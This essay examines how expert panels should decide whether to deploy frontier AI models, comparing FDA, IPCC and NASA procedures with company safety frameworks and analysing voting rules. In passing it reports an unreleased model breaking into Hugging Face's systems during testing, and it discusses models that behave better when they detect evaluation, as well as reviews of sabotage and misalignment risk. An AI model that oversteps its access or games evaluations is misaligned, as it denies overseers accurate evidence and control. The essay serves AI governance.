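# How expert panels should make go or no-go decisions on frontier AI deployment

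## What a go or no-go panel does

A go or no-go decision is a choice about whether to take a specific risky step now, later, on conditions or not at all. In frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, the step is usually deploying a newly trained model. By then the developer's staff have tested the model for dangerous abilities and tested its safeguards, but the results are often open to interpretation. One specialist may think the model would give real help to a novice trying to make a pathogen, while another thinks the safeguards would catch nearly every such request. Another month of testing might narrow their disagreement, but it would also delay any benefits from the model, and a competitor may release something similar with less care.

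A go or no-go panel is a group of experts that considers a proposed deployment before the release authority decides whether to proceed. The release authority is the person or body that makes the final decision and answers for it, such as a chief executive, a company board, or a government agency. An advisory panel makes a recommendation, which the release authority may overrule. A binding panel can stop the deployment by saying no. Some panels are part of the developer, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and others are part of the state.

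The usual reason for asking a group is that no one person knows enough. Judging an AI model may take a virologist, a computer-security specialist and someone who understands how the tests can go wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives much the same reason for its outside committees, adding that their advice comes from people outside the government and that patients and others get a chance to speak. A group also makes it harder for the model's developers, who stand to gain from a "yes", to be its only judges. None of this guarantees a better answer, since groups make their own kinds of mistakes.

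A panel can err by approving a step it should have stopped (a false go) or by stopping one it should have approved (a false no-go). With a cancer drug, a false go exposes patients to a treatment that does not work, while a false no-go keeps a working one from people who may have few alternatives. The harm from a false go may show up, and investigators can then try to trace it, but a false no-go usually leaves nothing to find because the step never happened. A panel can therefore go a long time without discovering that it is too strict.

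An AI model may be deployed in two steps. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model; external release makes it available to outsiders. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first. Outsiders know far less about how developers make that decision than about how they decide on external release. A panel that meets only before external release may therefore be reviewing a model that the company has already used for some time. External release also comes in degrees. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, admit a limited set of users, or widen access gradually, so a panel has more options than "yes" and "no".

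The material a panel reviews also varies. It may be a set of test results or an argument built from them, such as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for letting a few hundred researchers use a model under supervision does not justify offering it to the public. Engineers in several older industries routinely write safety cases. Ziosi and colleagues found that a few AI developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun to use them for particular risks.

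### Three older bodies

Other fields have long experience of decisions like this one, or of near relatives of it.

The FDA decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States. When the head of a review division wants outside advice, the agency can put the question to an advisory committee. The FDA says a committee ordinarily has nine standing members, including the chair, and temporary members can join when a meeting needs other expertise. Members receive briefing documents in advance. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), recommends that these documents include the voting questions where possible. At the public meeting, the company and the agency's scientists both present, and members of the public may speak. The committee discusses the matter before it votes, and the wording of the question should not lead members towards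 an answer. Members vote simultaneously so that they don't influence each other's votes, and an official reads out each name and vote for the record. Members may then explain their votes. The FDA makes the final decision. It generally follows the committee's recommendation but is not legally required to, and it did not follow the recommendation on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

Replimune's melanoma treatment, RP1, went through these steps in the summer of 2026, after the FDA had rejected it twice. The briefing documents suggested that the company's statistical method had inflated the response figures in its main trial, which had no comparison group. Replimune's shares fell by about 38%, as Carey reported in *Replimune's rollercoaster*. On 30 July, the committee voted ten to three that the trial's efficacy results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful", according to Gardner (2026) in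 *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*. The vote was a judgement about the evidence, and the FDA still had to decide whether to approve the treatment. If it had refused again, the company would have had to wait for another trial, with results expected in late 2027. On 6 August, the FDA (2026) granted accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market on early signs of benefit while the company works to confirm them.

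The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, works on a much longer cycle. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2013), scientists draft a long report from the published literature. Experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second. The co-chairs of the working group responsible for the report also prepare a short Summary for Policymakers. Governments send written comments on the summary and then meet to approve it line by line. The scientists attend and check that every change agrees with the long report. The long report needs only what the IPCC (2024) calls "acceptance", a lighter endorsement without line-by-line discussion. Once the working group has approved the summary, the full Panel cannot change it and can only note substantial disagreements and formally accept it.

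Line-by-line approval works by consensus, which means that no member maintains a formal objection. A delegate may dislike a sentence and still let it pass. Under the IPCC's principles (2013), delegates should use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus. If they fail, the rules for approving reports require that the differing views be explained and, on request, recorded.

The IPCC approves statements, not actions. Its summaries must be relevant to policy without recommending any, so a delegate who holds out delays a sentence, while a holdout on a release panel may delay a product. The wording still has consequences, because approved statements are generally expected not to be reopened in other international forums, above all the UN climate negotiations, according to *Governmental Approval*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press. A release panel can therefore learn from the IPCC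 how to word findings and handle disagreement about them, but little about when to say "go".

A flight readiness review at NASA, the US space agency, does end in an action, and for commercial crew flights the vehicle belongs to a private company. Under NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021), which covers flights of NASA astronauts to the International Space Station, the company certifies that its spacecraft is ready, and NASA must substantiate that claim before its crew may fly. The programme holds a review first, and then the agency does. At the programme review, each responsible organisation reports in turn: the company, the NASA offices that follow particular systems, the directorate that represents the astronauts, and the "technical authorities", who are engineering, safety and health specialists with their own reporting line. They set out what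 work remains open, what has gone wrong on earlier flights and what residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) NASA would be accepting. The chair then polls the board. Members speak for their own areas, but NASA also expects them to comment on other members' areas. The agency-level review also ends with a poll, which its chair, a NASA associate administrator, takes into account when making the final decision.

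Under NASA's rules, a member of such a board can agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. Members can therefore all answer "go" despite considerable private doubt. NASA held such a poll on 12 March 2026 for Artemis II, its mission to send four astronauts around the Moon. "All the teams polled 'go'", said NASA official Lori Glaze (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). The 1 April launch attempt still depended on completing the remaining work, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026).

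The crewed-flight poll is formally advisory, because the chair only has to consider it. NASA also uses binding polls. For launches it buys from commercial providers, NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005), a directive still in force, provides for a last poll about five minutes before lift-off. The countdown cannot enter its final phase without a "go" from every party polled. Formal reviews do not guarantee a safe launch, and the shuttle Challenger went through them before it was lost in 1986.

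### How the AI case differs

An AI panel has no settled test of safety to apply. In aviation, the regulator sets an acceptable frequency for catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to meet it. NASA assigns each written requirement to an owner, who has to show that the spacecraft meets it. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus in frontier AI. Developers there mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards. Some halt release or development when a model reaches a threshold, while others add the next set of protections. Many include no margin for error in the tests.

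Part of the difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no defined limits on its use, whereas a drug has a stated medical use and a flight has a mission plan. The model's abilities also depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Experts can still disagree when the tests are settled. In the RP1 case, the agency's scientists and the committee disagreed about whether the trial could be interpreted at all, but both sides knew the strengths and weaknesses of clinical trials well.

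An AI panel also has much less time, because developers often have only weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The IPCC normally allows eight weeks for expert review alone, and NASA's plan for crewed flights puts the first mission review at least four months before launch. The FDA needs to give only 15 days' notice of a committee meeting, but by then the drug's trials have usually taken years. Evidence on an AI model can also become outdated, as users and developers find ways to get more out of the model after testing. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin partly for this reason.

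The developer also holds most of the evidence. Drug companies likewise run their own trials, and spacecraft companies write their own certification packages, but they face stronger reviewers than AI developers do. FDA scientists could challenge Replimune's statistics in public. In higher-risk areas, NASA runs its own models and simulations on the company's detailed data, and the company cannot fly NASA's crew without the agency's approval. Outside evaluators of AI mostly see what the developer agrees to show them. The EU's rules require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a release, but some researchers suspect that companies largely lack formal procedures for deciding on internal deployment.

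Finally, a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. The milder problem is that evaluators fail to draw out everything the model can do, so a low score reflects a weak test. More seriously, the model may detect signs of an artificial setting and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Patients in drug trials also act differently when doctors are watching them, but trial designers can account for this with a comparison group that doctors watch just as closely. AI evaluators have no equally dependable remedy. A reassuring result can mean that the model is safe or that the test missed the behaviour it was meant to find, and a panel has to judge which is more likely before giving the result any weight.

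## Who approves frontier models today

The company that builds a frontier model normally decides whether to release it. Any published rules for this decision are usually in the company's frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which catastrophic risks it tests for, what safeguards it will use and who decides. Twelve companies published frameworks after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The evaluation group METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found safeguards for deployment in all twelve but capability thresholds in only nine. OpenAI's framework has the most detailed account of a go or no-go panel.

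### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical must have them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

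Before a deployment, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for further assessment, such as a laboratory study or a test by outside evaluators. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also considers a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in the proposed deployment, matches each one to safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work and assesses the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing the risk.

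Under Appendix B of the framework, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. There is no voting rule, so in principle a chair could recommend deployment against the wishes of most members.

OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. It does not promise to record who disagreed. A careful chair would probably describe a serious disagreement anyway, but the chief executive could receive a recommendation with no sign that the group was split.

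The chief executive or delegate then makes the go or no-go decision and accepts the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group only advises, and leadership may decide without it. In the framework's words, the group cannot "filibuster". Some such rule makes sense, because a group that could hold up a release by never reaching a conclusion would in effect be a binding panel. But a deadline would have been enough to prevent that. The rule as written lets leadership bypass the group at any time without having to explain why. OpenAI does commit to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

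The group approves threat models on its own, which describe how a dangerous ability could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework applies in doubtful cases, a power that could matter a good deal for internal deployment. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but if an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) is used only inside the company, someone has to judge whether it is a substantial enough advance in capability to be covered.

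The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* describes it as an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. However, the framework does not require the committee to review a model before release. If the committee objects afterwards, OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but some users may already have done harm with it.

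The person the advisory group advises also appoints its members. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent of NASA's separate reporting line or the FDA's outside members, although the group may ask independent experts for an opinion.

### Changes at OpenAI in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its forthcoming Astra model might also have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI said the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

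OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. It was still using the old version on 1 September, when it placed Astra at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Appendix B therefore remains the best guide to who decides, though practice may have changed since.

OpenAI has been adding checks at earlier points. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework to set out the details.

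OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Internal deployment deserves a review because it gives the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. It is less clear who has to sign off. 日本時事新聞 reported that the board's committee oversees the decisions at each stage and that the Safety Advisory Group may check them, which is weaker than requiring the group to do so.

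The advisory group's decisions can be only as good as the reports it receives, and there is also some doubt about the staff work behind those reports. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Separately, OpenAI has let four outside organisations assess its models from inside the company, under a pilot described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

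### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model, with no standing panel. The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) examined this version in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The two decision-makers received staff reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and could ask for feedback from inside and outside the company. They shared the outcome with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The Trust received deployment decisions before Anthropic went ahead, along with the safeguards report and any feedback. Stelling and colleagues describe the Trust as informed and consulted, and mention no veto.

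An arrangement like this makes clear who answers for a release and gives an outside body some warning. But Anthropic's version also gave one officer a lot of responsibility. Staff who thought the company was breaking its own policy could report this anonymously to the same officer who approved deployments. Anthropic promised a separate route to the board for complaints about the officer's conduct. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them.

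In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3, which removed its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. Version 2.2 shows how Anthropic made deployment decisions in 2025, and Anthropic's current procedure may differ.

Google DeepMind discloses much less. Its framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, and Stelling and colleagues could not determine whether these bodies advise or oversee. An outsider cannot tell from the framework who would recommend against a release or who could overrule that advice. The company may well have a clear internal procedure, but if so, it has chosen not to publish it.

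Some of the clearer arrangements are at companies that are not at the frontier. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a Frontier AI Governance Board with four members: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Membership is tied to these jobs, so nobody can pick a friendly panel for a particular release, but the first two probably work in the same chain of command. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves final decisions to its board or a risk management committee.

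If a model exceeds a critical threshold, Amazon staff must report it to senior leadership. The report goes to the chief security officer, the company's lawyers and the senior vice-president in charge of the team that developed the model. The senior vice-president is likely to know the model well and also to want it released.

The table compares five developers. Every row except OpenAI's is based on Stelling and colleagues' reading of the frameworks. "Not stated" means that the published framework contains no rule on the point. "Not assessed" means that Stelling and colleagues had no criterion for it.

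| Developer | Appointment | Voting rule | Duty to record dissent | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Leadership appoints members for one-year terms, and the chair | Not stated; the chair makes the group's final decisions | Not stated; OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning | Chief executive or delegate; the board may reverse |
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | No standing panel | No panel to vote | Not assessed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
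| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "governance bodies" | Not assessed | Not assessed | Unclear |
| G42 | Four members, by job title | Not assessed | Not assessed | Unclear; the governance board can plausibly challenge management |
| Naver | Board or risk management committee | Not assessed | Not assessed | Board or risk management committee |

OpenAI's written procedure, the fullest of the five, has no counterpart to the FDA's public, named votes.

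### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues did most of this work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They compared the twelve frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on every criterion and supported each score with quotations. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider". One researcher first assessed the governance criteria and another assessed the rest, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

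Anthropic scored highest with only 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best performer on every criterion would still score only 54%. On governance alone, such a company would score 75%, against a median of 20%. They suggest that companies could improve their governance by borrowing from banking, nuclear power and aviation, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, the lack of such methods is a poor reason for a company to keep its approval procedure vague.

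One governance criterion was whether the company had a defined protocol for go or no-go decisions. Overall, the twelve companies were stronger on this than on any other part of decision-making.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Go or no-go protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 49% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 75% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 50% or more |
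| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 50% or more |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 50% or more |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 50% or more |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% |

According to Stelling and colleagues, the six companies that scored 75% have clear criteria for when a model may go ahead, including who decides and on what basis. Meta is one of them, yet it scored only 15% for governance overall. A company can have a clear protocol and still leave the decision to a few executives whom nobody is in a position to challenge. Of the twelve companies, eight scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, seven scored zero for internal audit, and seven scored 10% or less for having someone whose job is to challenge management. OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee but only 50% on this last measure, and Stelling and colleagues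 noted that its leadership can decide without the committee.

Elsewhere, Stelling and colleagues complain that most frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. This is hard to reconcile with the good marks for go or no-go protocols. Perhaps many protocols name the person who signs off but don't specify whether anyone else can stop the release.

I would not read much into the ranking itself.

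Reasonable scorers could easily disagree about Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that was scored. A separate scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. Much of the difference comes from what each one measures, since Stelling and colleagues looked only at written commitments. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, to write its framework.

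A more basic problem is that companies may do better or worse than they promise. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual published summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Another company might have a strong internal panel it has never publicly described. Companies also earn credit under the criteria for having a process, whether or not it is any good. A company could score well for its capability thresholds even if it had set them too high to catch a dangerous model.

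### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

Governments have started to attach legal consequences to these frameworks. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's transparency law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

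The California approach gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. A company is much less likely to break a commitment if it writes that it "may consult experts as appropriate" than if it promises a vote of its safety panel before every release. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and see this as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

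OpenAI addresses both sets of rules in one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under the new framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it must write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that reasoning. This written justification would give a panel specific claims to test.

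The legal framework did little to change who makes deployment decisions. It refers back to Appendix B for these decisions, and OpenAI (2026) said when publishing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The legal framework does add one body, the board of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, but it does not explicitly give that board the power to block a release.

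It does make changes to the rules easier to follow. OpenAI must present material revisions to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board, and publish them with reasons within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had found that some companies weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. For example, xAI's February 2025 version committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. The August version instead said that xAI might give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications.

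In the United States, the White House has also obtained voluntary commitments from developers. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

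Outside auditors could still fill a gap, since few frameworks provide for internal audit, but their usefulness will depend largely on what they are free to report. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had committed to letting outside evaluators write their findings without interference. Auditors also usually check whether a company followed its procedure, which does not give them the power to stop a release.

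Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving the government this kind of power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which he published in November, calls for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

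The proposal would give a public authority a binding veto, which neither the Accord nor OpenAI's own framework provides. It would also apply earlier than most release panels do, because the government could block a training run before there is a finished model to review. Officials would have to rely on forecasts of what the model could do and on evidence from earlier models.

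## The question the panel answers

The wording of the question can determine a panel's answer, whoever makes the final decision. Suppose that four of nine members would release a model to the public, two would offer it only to vetted researchers, and three would withhold it. The panel would vote five to four against public release if the chair asked about that, but six to three against withholding the model if the chair asked about that instead. Neither vote would show that two members favour a limited release.

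The wording of the question also determines whether doubt counts for or against release. A member who finds the tests inconclusive would answer "no" both to "Has the company shown that this model is safe?" and to "Is there good evidence that this model is dangerous?" The first "no" counts against release and the second counts in favour, because the first question puts the burden of proof on the company and the second puts it on those who oppose release.

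METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how a small change in the question can change a panel's decision. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, the reviewers agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A panel that considered only the present risk might have said "go", while one that considered the threshold might have asked for stronger precautions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* addressed a third question, whether Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The reviewers judged that it did not, which leaves open whether the conclusion was true.

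The question also has to specify what the company would release. If the chair asks only "Is the model safe?", one member may picture it answering questions in a chat window, while another pictures it working for days with internet access. A better question would be "Should the company offer this version, with the safeguards in the report, to 500 vetted security researchers for 60 days?"

### How the FDA words its questions

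In its 2008 guidance, the FDA recommends voting questions with few qualifiers and no double or triple negatives. Before the vote, the chair or an official should invite and answer questions about the meaning. Nobody should discuss the wording during the vote, partly because a late comment could leave members answering different questions. If the result reveals a misunderstanding, the chair or the responsible official may reword the question and hold another vote. Allowing a second vote is sensible, but it would also let a chair who disliked the first result try again, so a panel should keep both results on record.

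Members can vote yes, vote no, or abstain. Abstentions are hard to interpret, because one member may lack the expertise to answer while another thinks that nobody could answer from the available evidence. On an AI panel, the second reason suggests a problem with the tests, so the chair should ask members why they abstained.

A short question can combine two separate ones. The Replimune committee voted on whether the trial's results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful". A member could vote no because the results were impossible to interpret without a comparison group, or because the benefit seemed too small. The ten members who voted yes endorsed both parts, but it was unclear which part the three who voted no had rejected until they explained their votes.

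The FDA largely controls which questions its committees consider. A chair who wants to add one should first check with officials that it fits the announced topic and does not affect the screening for conflicts of interest. An AI panel probably needs more freedom to choose its questions, particularly if the developer's staff write them. Otherwise it might have to vote on the safeguards even if its main worry is that the capability tests were too weak.

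Some questions are better discussed without a vote. FDA committees typically don't vote on the design of a clinical trial or a draft of agency guidance. "What could these tests have missed?" is a useful question for an AI panel, but members can't answer it with a yes or no.

### Voting on approval or on the evidence

The FDA's guidance does not specify when a committee should vote. Some committees vote on matters close to approval and others on narrower scientific points. Robert Califf, as FDA commissioner, wanted meetings to focus less on votes and more on full discussion, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Peter Stein, director of the agency's Office of New Drugs, disagreed, arguing that a vote makes members explain their yes or no. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) proposed that the FDA call for a vote at every committee meeting that reviews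 a medical product.

Even if a committee votes, it is not obvious that it should vote on approval. Its members are chosen for their scientific knowledge, but approval also depends on a legal standard and on how much risk to accept, and the agency has to answer for both. This is a good reason to ask the committee only about the evidence. But the agency can then approve or refuse without openly overruling the committee. After the Replimune vote, the FDA could have refused approval while saying it agreed with the committee about the data.

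The argument for voting only on the evidence is weaker for AI than for drugs. The FDA does not profit from the drugs it approves, but the release authority for an AI model is usually an executive of the company that will sell it. If the panel judges only the evidence, that executive decides alone how much risk the public should bear. An AI panel should therefore vote on the release itself. It should also vote on the reasons, because a majority for release can hide a serious disagreement about why the model is safe.

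### When members agree for different reasons

Suppose a panel of three accepts the rule that a release is acceptable if either the model is too weak to do severe harm or its safeguards are adequate. The members judge the model as follows.

| Member | Is the model too weak to do severe harm? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Is release acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
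| C | No | No | No |
| Panel | No, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 |

Each member is consistent, but the panel is not. It has approved the release while rejecting both of the grounds that could justify it.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied this problem in courts with several judges, including in *The One and the Many* (1993). In a standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of judges can accept each point while a different majority finds the defendant not liable. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit treated this as a general problem of group judgement, now known as the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), they proved that no voting method can meet four reasonable conditions at once: handling any consistent set of individual views, giving members equal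 weight, treating every proposition in the same way, and always producing a complete and consistent set of group judgements. In practice, panels usually give up equal treatment of propositions, giving priority to either the grounds or the conclusion.

If a panel holds itself to its earlier answers, the order of the questions can determine the result. Suppose the three members vote first on whether the model is too weak and then on whether the safeguards are adequate. They reject both claims, so they have to refuse the release. If they vote on release first, they approve it. They then reject the claim that the model is too weak, so to stay consistent they have to say that the safeguards are adequate, which two of the three don't believe.

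On a larger panel, nearly every member can favour release even though a majority rejects each ground for it. Suppose four of nine members accept only the model's weakness as a ground for release, another four accept only the safeguards, and the last accepts neither. The panel favours release by eight to one but rejects each ground by five to four, so requiring a supermajority for release would not reveal the problem.

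There are good arguments for voting on the conclusion. The release authority needs to know what to do, and members may have good reasons that don't fit the listed grounds. Voting on the grounds also gives members a reason to misreport their views. Member A wants the release to go ahead and could secure it by falsely accepting the safeguards, because A and B would then form a majority for that ground.

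Voting on grounds gives the panel reasons it can defend and later check, and lets it see where more testing would help. When either ground alone is enough to justify release, this method can never be more permissive than a vote on release, because any majority that accepts a ground must also accept the release.

In a simple example, voting on the grounds instead of on release prevents many wrong approvals but adds a few wrong refusals. Suppose three members each have a 20% chance of misjudging each ground, and their errors are independent. If the model is dangerous and its safeguards are poor, a vote on release wrongly approves it about 30% of the time, while a vote on grounds does so about 20% of the time. If the safeguards are poor but the model is too weak to do severe harm, a vote on release wrongly blocks it about 7% of the time and a vote on grounds about 9%. Real members read the same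 reports and tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual figures would differ.

The advantage reverses when a release must pass every test. Suppose a model must be acceptable on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and each of three members objects to a different one. The model passes on each risk by two to one, although all three members would refuse the release. A cautious panel should therefore hold both kinds of vote and say "go" only if the release passes both.

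### Low risk, but for which reason?

Something similar happened when METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several others concern how well aligned the models are, and two concern how likely safeguards are to mitigate a catastrophe.

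In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. But they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

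METR was reviewing a document, not voting on a release, so the parallel is not exact. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues report no redactions and no changes to their conclusions. Still, if someone had asked both organisations only whether the risk was low, both would have said yes, and their answers would not have shown the disagreement.

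The disagreement matters most for the next model. A model's weakness is no reason to release a stronger successor, whereas good safeguards might still work. Anthropic lists two relevant limitations of its argument: models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited capabilities when it agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Anthropic had argued that its assessment would cover some future models too. Anyone who accepts such an argument because the current models are weak has to check that the later ones are still weak.

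When a panel's members agree for different reasons, they should first find out whether they disagree about a testable fact. Suppose member A would approve a model because it is weak, while member B does not think it is weak but trusts its safeguards. A study of how much the model helps novices might resolve that disagreement. If a majority then accepts one of the reasons, the panel can approve the release and record that reason. The approval should lapse if that reason stops holding. A's would stop holding if new tools made the model much more capable, and B's if users found a reliable way around the safeguards.

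If no ground for release wins a majority, the panel should not treat the result as an ordinary "go". In the example, eight of nine experts favour release, but five think the model could do severe harm and five think the safeguards are inadequate. Majorities that narrow are a weak reason to block a model permanently, though a good reason to ask for another test or to start with fewer users.

### More answers than yes and no

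A panel can give a more useful answer if the ballot offers more than two options. Each option should be detailed enough for the company to act on.

| Answer | Meaning | What the panel should specify |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Release the model as proposed | The version, users and safeguards that the approval covers |
| Go on conditions | Release it with specific changes | Each change, its deadline and who will check it |
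| Limited release | Restrict the users, uses or abilities | Who gets access and what would justify widening it |
| More evidence | Make no decision yet | The missing test, the results that would change the answer and a date |
| No-go | Do not release the model in this form | The reason, and what would have to change |

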